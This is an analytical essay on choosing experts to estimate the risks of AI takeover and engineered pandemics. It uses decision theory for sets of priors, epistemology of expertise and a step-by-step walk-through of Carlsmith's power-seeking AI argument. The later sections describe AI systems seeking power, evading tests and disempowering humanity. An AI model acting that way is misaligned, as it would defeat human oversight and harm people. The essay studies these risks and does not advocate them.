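# Which disciplines count as domain experts on AI takeover and engineered pandemic risk

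## Why the choice of experts sets the range of risk estimates

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die out. An engineered pandemic would begin with the release, on purpose or by accident, of a pathogen that people had deliberately modified or built. No AI takeover has happened, and nobody has shown that any past pandemic began with an engineered pathogen, so neither probability can be calculated from past cases. Anyone who needs an estimate has to rely on people's judgment, and must first decide whom to ask.

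Several groups can claim expertise on AI takeover or engineered pandemics, but none has studied the whole path to either catastrophe. Machine learning researchers design and train AI systems. Alignment researchers work on making those systems pursue intended goals, and on what happens if they do not. Economists study how quickly firms take up a new technology. For pandemics, virologists know how pathogens infect and change, epidemiologists know how diseases spread through populations, and biosecurity specialists, often from a policy or security background, work on preventing misuse and accidental release. Superforecasters are generalists who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on short-run political questions, and they need not know any of these subjects in depth.

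Some of the disagreement between experts comes from wording. Much of the writing on AI uses the term "loss of control", which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international panel, defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject covers only active cases, in which AI systems undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passive cases, in which people gradually cede control. Someone estimating the risk of loss of control in this wider sense should give a higher number than someone estimating the risk of takeover, even if they agree on all the facts.

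Differences in question wording don't fully explain the range of risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute and Bridget Williams reported that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, seven biorisk experts gave a median probability of 1.01% that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' median was 0.012%. Both groups answered the same question, which defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. Both figures combine engineered and natural pathogens.

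### Sets of priors and maxmin expected utility

When estimates are that far apart, a decision maker can choose one, average them, or keep them all. Keeping them all produces a set of priors, which are probability estimates the decision maker treats as admissible because nothing justifies a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one definite probability. A set can show differences in evidence that a single number hides. Someone who has to give one probability of heads will say 0.5 both for a coin that landed heads in half of a hundred tosses and for an untossed coin of unknown bias. Someone using a set will give 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

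The decision maker still needs a rule for acting on the set. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) supplied the best-known one. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences, because preferring black from A means that the probability is below one half, and preferring red from A means that it is above one half.

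Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person knows too little about urn B to settle on one prior, considers a set of them, and, disliking uncertainty, values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the person allows anything from 30 to 70 black balls, for instance, either bet on urn B counts as a 30% chance of winning, and either bet on urn A as a 50% chance. In symbols, the value of an act f is

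$$J(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)]$$

where C is the set of priors, u assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and E_p is the average of those numbers under the probability p. The decision maker works out the expected utility of an act under every prior in the set, keeps the smallest result, does the same for each other act, and picks the act whose smallest result is largest. Hence the name maxmin.

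Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if by this formula. Two of the conditions distinguish the theory from ordinary expected utility. Under certainty-independence, a person who prefers f to g still does after mixing each with the same sure thing. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either, so the person may prefer to hedge. The person's choices also determine the set C, but the theorem gives no guidance on which probabilities ought to be in it.

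Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, consider a decision maker who wants to know the chance of severe global warming and finds that the experts disagree. A very cautious person, they write, could use a set containing all the experts' estimates and every weighted average of them. The averages don't affect the result, because the lowest expected utility always occurs at one of the original estimates. They thought this option "a little extreme" and preferred to limit the weights that each expert can receive, but it shows most plainly how admitting a group of experts can widen the range of estimates.

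### A policy that lowers one risk

In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe would reduce utility by 1,000 units. A policy would reduce utility by 0.2 units whether or not the catastrophe happens, but would cut the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%. If p is the probability without the policy, expected utility is −1,000p without the policy and −0.2 − 900p with it. The policy is better when 100p exceeds 0.2, so when p is above 0.2%.

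Suppose a regulator consults one group, which puts p at 0.01%. Doing nothing then scores −0.1 and the policy scores −0.29, so she rejects the policy. She then consults a second group, which puts p at 1%. On that estimate, doing nothing scores −10 and the policy scores −9.2. These are each option's worst scores across the two groups, so under maxmin expected utility she adopts the policy, because −9.2 is better than −10. The first group still considers the policy a waste, but its opinion no longer affects her decision.

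Both options score worse as the catastrophe becomes more likely, so the minimum score for each always comes from the highest estimate in the set. The regulator could drop the group at 0.01%, or add another at one in a million, and her decision would stay the same. Adding a group at 5% would change the scores to −50 and −45.2 and strengthen the case for cutting the risk. The highest estimate, p, also determines how much she is willing to give up to cut the risk by a tenth. That cut is worth 100p units, which is 0.01 units at 0.01%, 1 unit at 1% and 5 units at 5%.

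The number of experts who hold each estimate doesn't affect the range either. Crès and colleagues point out that nine experts at 0.4 and one at 0.1 produce the same range as nine at 0.1 and one at 0.4. The number does affect an average. If nine experts estimate 0.01% and one estimates 1%, the average is 0.109%, which is under the threshold, so a regulator who averaged would reject the policy she would adopt under maxmin expected utility.

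The invented estimates are about as far apart as the tournament's medians for pathogens. If the threshold fell between those two medians, the decision would depend on whether the seven biorisk experts were in the set.

### A policy that lowers one risk and raises another

The highest estimate determines the choice in this way only if the groups disagree about nothing else. Many policies affect both risks. For example, a regulation that delays the release of the most capable AI models might cut the probability of an AI takeover by a tenth but raise the probability of an engineered pandemic by a tenth, because it also delays AI tools for designing vaccines. In this example, the regulation costs 0.2 units and either catastrophe costs 1,000. Alignment researchers put takeover at 1% and an engineered pandemic at 0.1%, while biosecurity specialists put takeover at 0.01% and an engineered pandemic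 at 1%. The regulator can also require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which costs another 0.2 units and cuts the pandemic probability by a tenth. If she does both, the two effects on pandemic risk roughly cancel.

| Option | Alignment researchers' estimates | Biosecurity specialists' estimates | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −11 | −10.1 | −11 |
| Delay AI models | −10.3 | −11.29 | −11.29 |
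| Screen DNA orders | −11.1 | −9.3 | −11.1 |
| Do both | −10.4 | −10.49 | −10.49 |

A regulator who has consulted only alignment researchers, and is considering only the delay, adopts it because −10.3 is better than −11. If she also consults biosecurity specialists, the worst case for the delay drops to −11.29, and she rejects it. Her decision changes because the specialists' estimate gives the side effect more weight than the benefit, even though the alignment researchers haven't changed their view.

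Screening on its own also fails to beat doing nothing, even though it reduces one risk without raising another. The worst case for doing nothing comes from the alignment researchers, who fear a takeover and think a pandemic unlikely, and on their estimates screening is not worth its price. The two measures together do beat doing nothing, because each helps in the case where the other does badly. The uncertainty aversion condition allows for this kind of hedging. A regulator who considered one proposal at a time would reject both.

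Adam Elga illustrated this difficulty in 2010 with a pair of bets. One loses 10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the other has the payoffs reversed. Either bet alone could lose 10, but the two together guarantee a gain of 5. Elga argued that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could require someone to accept at least one of the bets, and that beliefs should therefore not be represented by sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded in an erratum that some rules do require it. A regulator who uses maxmin expected utility would do better to compare whole packages of decisions than to judge each decision separately.

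The table also depends on counting each group's estimates for both dangers. If the regulator instead accepts alignment researchers only on takeover and biosecurity specialists only on pandemics, she uses 1% for each danger. Doing nothing then scores −20, the delay −20.2, screening −19.2 and both measures −19.4. She would now choose screening alone, although neither group has changed its opinions.

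### Rules that give weight to the low estimates

Maxmin expected utility is the most cautious of several rules for acting on a set. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) sets out a more general one, alpha-maxmin, which values an act by

$$\alpha \times \text{worst expected utility} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best expected utility}$$

with α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and setting it to 0 judges every act by its best case. In the example with one risk and estimates of 0.01% and 1%, the regulator adopts the policy when α is above about 0.19. The low estimate now counts, but its exact size hardly does: if the sceptical group said zero instead of 0.01%, the cut-off would move only to 0.20. Most of the sceptics' influence comes from the weight α gives to their end of the range.

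*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) gives a practical reason for using alpha-maxmin. It needs only the set of priors, whereas the smooth model also requires a probability for each prior and the variational model requires a penalty for each. A regulator using either of these alternatives has to state how far she trusts each group. That may be a virtue, but she would need grounds for those judgments.

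Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish from their own, gives equal weight to the highest and lowest estimates in this example. Regret is the shortfall from the best option on a given estimate. If the group at 0.01% is right, adopting the policy wastes 0.19 units; if the group at 1% is right, rejecting it forgoes 0.8. Rejecting the policy has the larger possible regret, so the regulator adopts it, as she would whenever the highest and lowest estimates average more than 0.2%. With estimates of 0.01% and 0.3%, she would reject it, whereas under maxmin expected utility the 0.3% estimate would be enough for her to adopt it.

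A stricter standard requires unanimity. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing one act over another "objectively rational" only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if the choice is based on the worst case. By the objective standard, the regulator cannot rank the policy against doing nothing, since the group at 0.01% prefers inaction and the group at 1% prefers the policy. The low estimate, which has no effect under maxmin expected utility, here prevents the policy from being ranked above inaction. Two of the criteria that Troffaes (2018) compares in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* also leave both options open. Maximality discards an option only if some rival beats it under every probability, and E-admissibility keeps any option that is best under at least one. Under all three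 criteria, adding another group can reopen a settled comparison but cannot settle an open one.

### Who may enter the set

Each of these rules takes the set of estimates as given. If a regulator admits everyone with an opinion, the set will include someone who is certain of catastrophe. On that person's estimate, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 100 units, five hundred times the price in the example. Evidence would not solve the regulator's problem, because a person who starts at 0% or 100% and updates by the ordinary rule of probability never moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia, in which a set that runs from 0 to 1 still runs from 0 to 1 after any amount of inconclusive evidence.

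She cannot screen people by their answers either, because leaving out everyone above 0.2%, or everyone below it, would decide the policy question before she had looked at it. The organisers of the tournament that produced the 1.01% estimate recruited their experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and both Williams and the institute itself say the biorisk group is unlikely to represent its field. Under maxmin expected utility, the seven people in that group would still override every superforecaster in the tournament on a policy that only reduced the risk from pathogens. Whether they should depends on what they know about the events they were estimating, and on whether that kind of knowledge improves probability estimates.

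## What makes someone an expert on a question

People call someone an expert for at least four reasons: credentials, knowledge of a subject, skill at stating probabilities, and a record of correct predictions. A virologist with a doctorate and thirty years in the laboratory has credentials and knows a lot about viruses, but she may never have stated a probability that anyone checked. A superforecaster has a record of correct predictions but may know almost nothing about viruses.

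Skill at stating probabilities includes calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of superforecasters who assign 17% to various events and see roughly 17% of them happen. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Knowledgeable people can also be poorly calibrated. A doctor who can always pick out the sicker of two patients may still overstate the danger to both. A record of correct predictions is evidence of skill, but luck can produce one too. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right.

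The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. In the strong sense, an expert holds a large body of true beliefs about a subject and can apply them to new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what the leading researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the subject. Many people are experts on AI takeover in the weak sense, but they disagree so widely about its probability that they can't all be experts in the strong sense.

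### Contributing to a field and discussing it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) classified expertise by what it allows a person to do. In an example from their own work, a sociologist who studies physicists starts with no expertise in physics. After enough fieldwork, he can hold an interesting conversation with physicists about their research, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. He rarely acquires contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge to contribute to physics itself.

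Credentials are a poor guide to who can contribute. Collins and Evans illustrate this with Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater moved over the land, and in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists about how to limit the damage. The scientists were reluctant to listen. In Collins and Evans's view, the scientists needed to learn enough about sheep farming to understand the farmers, and the two kinds of knowledge could then be combined without the farmers learning radiation science.

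Collins and Evans also hold that scientists have no more authority than any other citizen outside their own specialisms. A machine learning researcher can contribute to the design of AI systems, but his qualifications give him no advantage in judging how governments would react to a system that resisted shutdown. A biosecurity specialist from a policy background may be able to question virologists intelligently without being able to run their experiments.

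### When experience teaches good judgment

Knowing a subject helps with prediction only under some conditions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes two. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied how experienced professionals make good decisions under pressure, and they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

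Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. By asking them about particular cases, researchers identified the cues they were using, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself.

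A virologist's hunch about whether a virus will grow in a particular line of cells deserves trust, because viruses and cells behave in much the same way from one experiment to the next, she has run hundreds of cultures, and she sees within days whether the cells have died. She has little to learn from when the question is whether a terrorist group will release an engineered virus in the next twenty years, since such groups are few, differ from one another and hide their plans. She will also wait up to twenty years for the answer, and a first decade without a release would be unsurprising whether the risk was high or low. From her knowledge of viruses, she can work out what such a group would have to do in the laboratory, but not whether anyone will try.

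Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that being very good in one domain helps little in others. Kahneman and Klein expect people to be skilled at some tasks within their job and not at others. Auditors who judge accounts well, for example, may miss signs of fraud. People don't reliably notice when they have moved from a task they are skilled at to one they aren't, so a virologist may feel as confident in judgments about terrorists as in judgments about cells.

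Bringing in a specialist on terrorism might not help much. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among astronomers, livestock judges and test pilots, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. They also describe long-term political forecasting as practically impossible, citing a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists' long-term political and economic forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

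Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition. Someone who calculates a probability from a tested model doesn't need years of practice at guessing it. They note that simple statistical formulas often beat people in irregular environments, because the formulas apply weak cues consistently. But building such a formula requires many similar cases, which AI takeover doesn't have.

### Five ways to choose between rival experts

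Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a regulator could use to choose between experts when she can't judge the science herself: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Some of this evidence is much harder to get when the experts are estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

The regulator can listen to arguments, but Goldman warns that an outsider won't be able to check many of an expert's premises. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some evidence that the first knows more. She should be wary of fluency, since a good debater can seem better informed than he is.

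*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, advises readers to assess the arguments on both sides for themselves. Philosophers have generally thought this a bad way to settle disputes between experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a large advantage over everyone else. That objection is weaker for AI takeover, because it is unclear whether anyone's training gives them an advantage on the whole question. It is stronger for engineered pandemics, because much of the argument depends on technical biology and specialists have good reason not to publish the details.

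Counting experts is also possible, but the count may mean little. Goldman shows why with a calculation. Let H be the claim in dispute, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

where X and Y stand for each expert's believing H. If X would believe H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the first fraction is 4, and someone who started at 50% should move to 80%. If Y is equally reliable and reached his view independently, the second fraction is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. If Y merely follows X 90% of the time, whether or not H is true, the second fraction is 1 and his agreement adds nothing.

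In *When experts disagree*, David Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that dependent opinions are always worthless as extra evidence and objects to an assumption in Goldman's proof. Even if he is right, a more basic difficulty remains for AI takeover and engineered pandemics. The 80% and the 20% describe how often X has been right and wrong about claims like H, so if nobody has ever checked X on such a claim, the regulator knows neither figure.

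A layperson could rely on ratings by other experts, including formal credentials. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement among experts, because a university gives degrees to people who have mastered the methods and facts its own experts consider fundamental. Universities grant degrees in virology and machine learning, but no comparable qualification exists for estimating the chance of an AI takeover.

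Even in established fields, ratings may be a poor guide to expertise. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields including medicine, epidemiology, ecology and animal health. After brief introductions, participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to answer factual questions in the field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed the results and answered again.

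People's scores for themselves closely matched the scores their peers gave them, with a correlation of 0.85. Peers also gave higher scores to people with more years of experience. But those scores had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the six groups, before or after the discussion.

The groups had only 13 to 25 people each, so status may still matter. After the discussion, people with higher status were at least slightly more accurate in five of the six groups, and in one group of 20 the correlation was 0.44, just short of significance. Even the strongest correlation, 0.47, would mean that status explained only about a fifth of the differences in accuracy. The questions were also about facts rather than forecasts, and everyone in the workshops had some relevant background. The study therefore gives a regulator little reason to prefer the most eminent virologist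 to another virologist, and she can't use it to judge whether a virologist will do better than a layperson. Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average after discussion was generally at least as accurate as the answer of its most highly regarded member.

A regulator can look for signs of interest or bias in experts before any catastrophe has happened. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The regulator can find out who pays each expert on AI or pandemics, but she will often find interests on both sides, since some earn their living by building AI and others by warning about it. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to detect, because the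 other experts in it whom she might consult will share the bias.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson in 2000 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether one happens. Someone whose predictions of this kind keep coming true must have some special knowledge, and a layperson can recognise this without sharing that knowledge. She can then extend some trust to people the expert has trained or recommends.

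Predictions of human extinction are hard to check, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, and survival is only weak evidence about which estimate was better. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%, while its biorisk experts put it at 1.01%. If humanity survives until then, the odds in favour of the superforecasters' estimate will rise by a factor of 0.99988/0.9899, or about 1.01. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then favour the superforecasters by 50.25% to 49.75%.

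### The argument that nobody is an expert

These difficulties have led some people to conclude that there are no experts on such catastrophes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the case in detail for human extinction caused by AI. With its premises set out separately, the argument runs as follows:

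1. An expert on the probability of an event must have a better basis for an estimate than an ordinary person has.
2. That basis can be a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or judgment that has proved accurate.
3. There is no record of similar events.
4. There is no reliable theory of how likely the event is.
5. Nobody has had feedback on their judgment of such events, and accuracy on other questions doesn't show accuracy on this one.
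6. So nobody is an expert on the probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they think governments should not restrict people's freedom because of these forecasts.

Their claim about the lack of similar events is plausible for AI. People have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The claim is only partly true for pandemics, because natural pandemics and laboratory accidents have happened.

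Theory can let scientists estimate the risk of a catastrophe they have never seen, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as impact energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts large enough to threaten humanity. There is no comparable physical model for AI takeover. Engineered pandemics fall somewhere in between. As Cosmos Institute points out, researchers could test epidemiological models of COVID-19 against actual deaths, although those models don't cover whether anyone will release a pathogen.

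Superforecasters matter most to the claim about judgment, since their main qualification is accuracy on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe him, because aliens are too unlike elections. They add that ordinary scoring can't reveal whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one scored higher on a standard logarithmic scoring rule.

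That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. That is still a lot, but researchers could find out which forecasters exaggerate the probability of rare events in general. They would still have to assume that the same people exaggerate, or don't, when the subject is AI.

Whether short-range skill carries over to long-range questions is also unknown. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on the matter. This supports a weaker conclusion than the argument's, namely that nobody has demonstrated expertise on these probabilities, though someone may still have it. In Goldman's terms, there could be an expert on AI takeover whom no outsider can identify. A regulator is hardly better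 off in that case, but she shouldn't treat all the estimates as equally bad just because she can't rank them.

The argument also doesn't show that the risk is low, because it counts as much against an estimate of 0.01% as against one of 10%. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* discusses why there is no robust expert consensus on when AI will transform the world. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* treats the lack of consensus about AI's dangers as a sign that the field is immature. It concedes that immaturity is usually reassuring, since physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb. But it argues that AI is an exception because companies can build more powerful systems without understanding how they work.

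### Being an expert on part of the question

The best reply to the argument is that a person can be an expert on part of a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic requires several steps, including the creation of a pathogen and its spread through a population, and people have had feedback on some of them. Virologists' cell cultures are relevant to creating a pathogen, and epidemiologists' models are relevant to its spread. The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

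Suppose a path to catastrophe has four steps, and specialists with good feedback put the probabilities of three of them at 50%, 20% and 10%. The product is 1%, so the probability of catastrophe by that path is at most 1%, however likely the fourth step is. The specialists have set this upper limit without being experts on the whole path. They haven't set a lower limit, because the fourth step might be almost impossible. The upper limit also covers only this path, and any other path to the same catastrophe would add to the total probability. This approach is therefore most useful where specialists can show that a step with good feedback is unlikely. If they find that all of those steps are likely, the estimate depends almost entirely on the step that nobody has had feedback on.

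A virologist who knows a step well may still be bad at estimating its probability, so she may need training or help from a skilled forecaster. Someone also has to combine the judgments from different fields. By Collins and Evans's reasoning, that person needn't be able to contribute to virology, epidemiology and the study of terrorism, but must understand each well enough to discuss it with the people who can. They compare this with managing a large physics project, where the manager often can't do the specialists' work but has done hands-on research in a related science and knows what it involves.

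### Choosing experts takes expertise

Whoever picks the specialists needs some way of recognising them. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. If only a doctor can recognise a doctor, a patient needs a doctor's advice to find one, and needs another doctor to recognise that adviser. Collins and Evans discuss a related problem they call the expert's regress. On this view, people can identify the experts in a controversy only once it is clear whose claims have won, which is usually after politicians have had to decide.

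Goldman proposes judging experts by their track records, which a layperson can check. This works for questions about parts of a catastrophe, though not for the catastrophe as a whole. A regulator who knows no virology can write down a virologist's predictions about next month's experiments and compare them with the results. Burgman and colleagues recommend this kind of testing because it was the only way to identify the accurate people in their workshops. They suggest taking questions from unpublished data, past cases and other countries, and having the people who need the answers set the tests. Only one of their 124 participants refused to let the researchers use his or her estimates.

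The test-setter still has to decide which questions are relevant. Collins and Evans say we must first judge which fields bear on a decision, and then who is an expert within each field. They discuss the second judgment at length but admit they have little more than tentative remarks on the first. They think ordinary members of society can rule out astrology, and that a relevant field should be continuous with the expertise of the scientists already working on the problem. The sheep farmers meet this criterion because they and the radiation scientists both knew about sheep. The criterion is much less helpful for AI takeover, where there is no settled group of scientists to compare a new field with. A regulator can make more progress by listing the steps a takeover would require and asking who has studied each one.

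## The steps to each catastrophe and who studies them

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided one route to AI takeover into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware), which would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

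| Step | Probability | Product so far | Who studies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | Machine learning researchers |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | Economists |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Alignment researchers |
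| Deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Alignment researchers, specialists in security and politics |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Specialists in security and politics |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Moral philosophers |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six figures in the paper unchanged. If the first step became certain and nothing else changed, the product would be 7.9%, so faster progress in AI can't explain the whole increase unless it also makes the later steps more likely, for example by leaving less time to solve alignment.

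A takeover is complete once AI systems have disempowered humanity, so Carlsmith's original figures imply a 5.4% chance of takeover by this route. This excludes his last step, which concerns how bad that would be.

### Who can judge Carlsmith's premises

Machine learning researchers are the obvious people to ask whether APS systems will be feasible. Economists would also need their help to judge whether companies will want such systems, because most of Carlsmith's doubt about incentives is technical. He thought collections of specialised programs might do the same jobs without any of them planning or understanding power, and a machine learning researcher would have to estimate how likely that is.

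Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the alignment step depends partly on how companies behave. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and he thought the prospect of lawsuits, regulation and public anger would discourage managers from using systems they didn't trust. An alignment researcher may know how well a test detects deception without knowing whether a company that is losing customers to a rival would act on the result.

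Knowledge of politics matters even more for the trillion-dollar step. Carlsmith compared that sum to about six Hurricane Katrinas and cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. He expected smaller failures to serve as warnings and thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid such losses. But he also expected some companies and governments to be much less careful than others, and the record on climate change made him pessimistic about international coordination. Scholars of regulation and international relations have studied these problems for decades, though in other industries.

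Few people have studied how damage on that scale might grow into a takeover. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treat it as a problem for emergency planners. They consider cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and recommend that governments prepare protocols in advance. Such planning may reduce the risk, but it doesn't show how often a response would succeed. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, use ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of AI risk.

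The last step, whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, is a question for moral philosophy. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in loosely defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Someone who expected AI systems to create a good world could therefore accept that a takeover would happen but deny that it would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith put a 5% chance on a takeover not being a catastrophe and admitted that he hadn't thought about it much.

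His answer hardly affects the product, but different people's estimates may end at different steps. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give a probability of "doom" from AI mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. An estimate of extinction has to include a step that isn't in Carlsmith's argument, in which the AI systems kill everyone.

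Carlsmith's probabilities for the two steps that machine learning researchers and economists know best multiply to 52%, an upper limit on this route that rules out very little. His probabilities for the next three steps, on alignment, large-scale damage and disempowerment, multiply to about 10%. A low estimate of takeover therefore depends mostly on these three steps, where the relevant experts have had the least feedback.

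### The steps to an engineered pandemic

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled a biological attack as a chain of steps from an actor's intent to a biological event. They wanted to know whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or from a handful of powerful actors. The model assumes that there are many weak actors and few strong ones, that an actor must pass every step, and that the chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve.

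A simplified example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose a thousand weak groups each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and one government has a 90% chance. With two steps, the expected number of successes is 10 among the weak groups and 0.8 for the government. With four steps, it is 0.1 and 0.66. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that the perpetrator of an attack would probably be a powerful actor, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on every actor.

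Montague (2023) attributes the opposite conclusion to them, that weak actors as a class make up most of the danger. The model gives this result for short chains. Montague also points out that the conclusion about who is most dangerous might not hold if one step is much harder than the rest. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how hard the steps are before she can choose her security experts. She should ask people who study state weapons programmes if the chain is long, and people who study terrorists and lone attackers if it is short.

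Sandberg and Nelson's chain ends with a biological event. For that event to become a pandemic, the pathogen must also spread widely and the response must fail to contain it. The full chain therefore has five steps: intent, capability, release, spread and failure of the response.

Security studies covers intent, but life scientists often give opinions on it. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 academic institutes. Most of them thought the risk of misuse was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years and that there had been only one large-scale case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001.

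Attacks could be rare because few people want to carry one out or because few are able to. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* favours the second explanation, and predicts that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Suppose one expert thinks that 10% of hostile groups would try and 1% of those would succeed, while another thinks that 1% would try and 10% of those would succeed. Both expect 0.1% of groups to succeed, so the record of past attacks can't show which expert is right. But if AI raised the chance of success to 50% for anyone who tried, the first expert's figure would rise to 5% and the second's to 0.5%.

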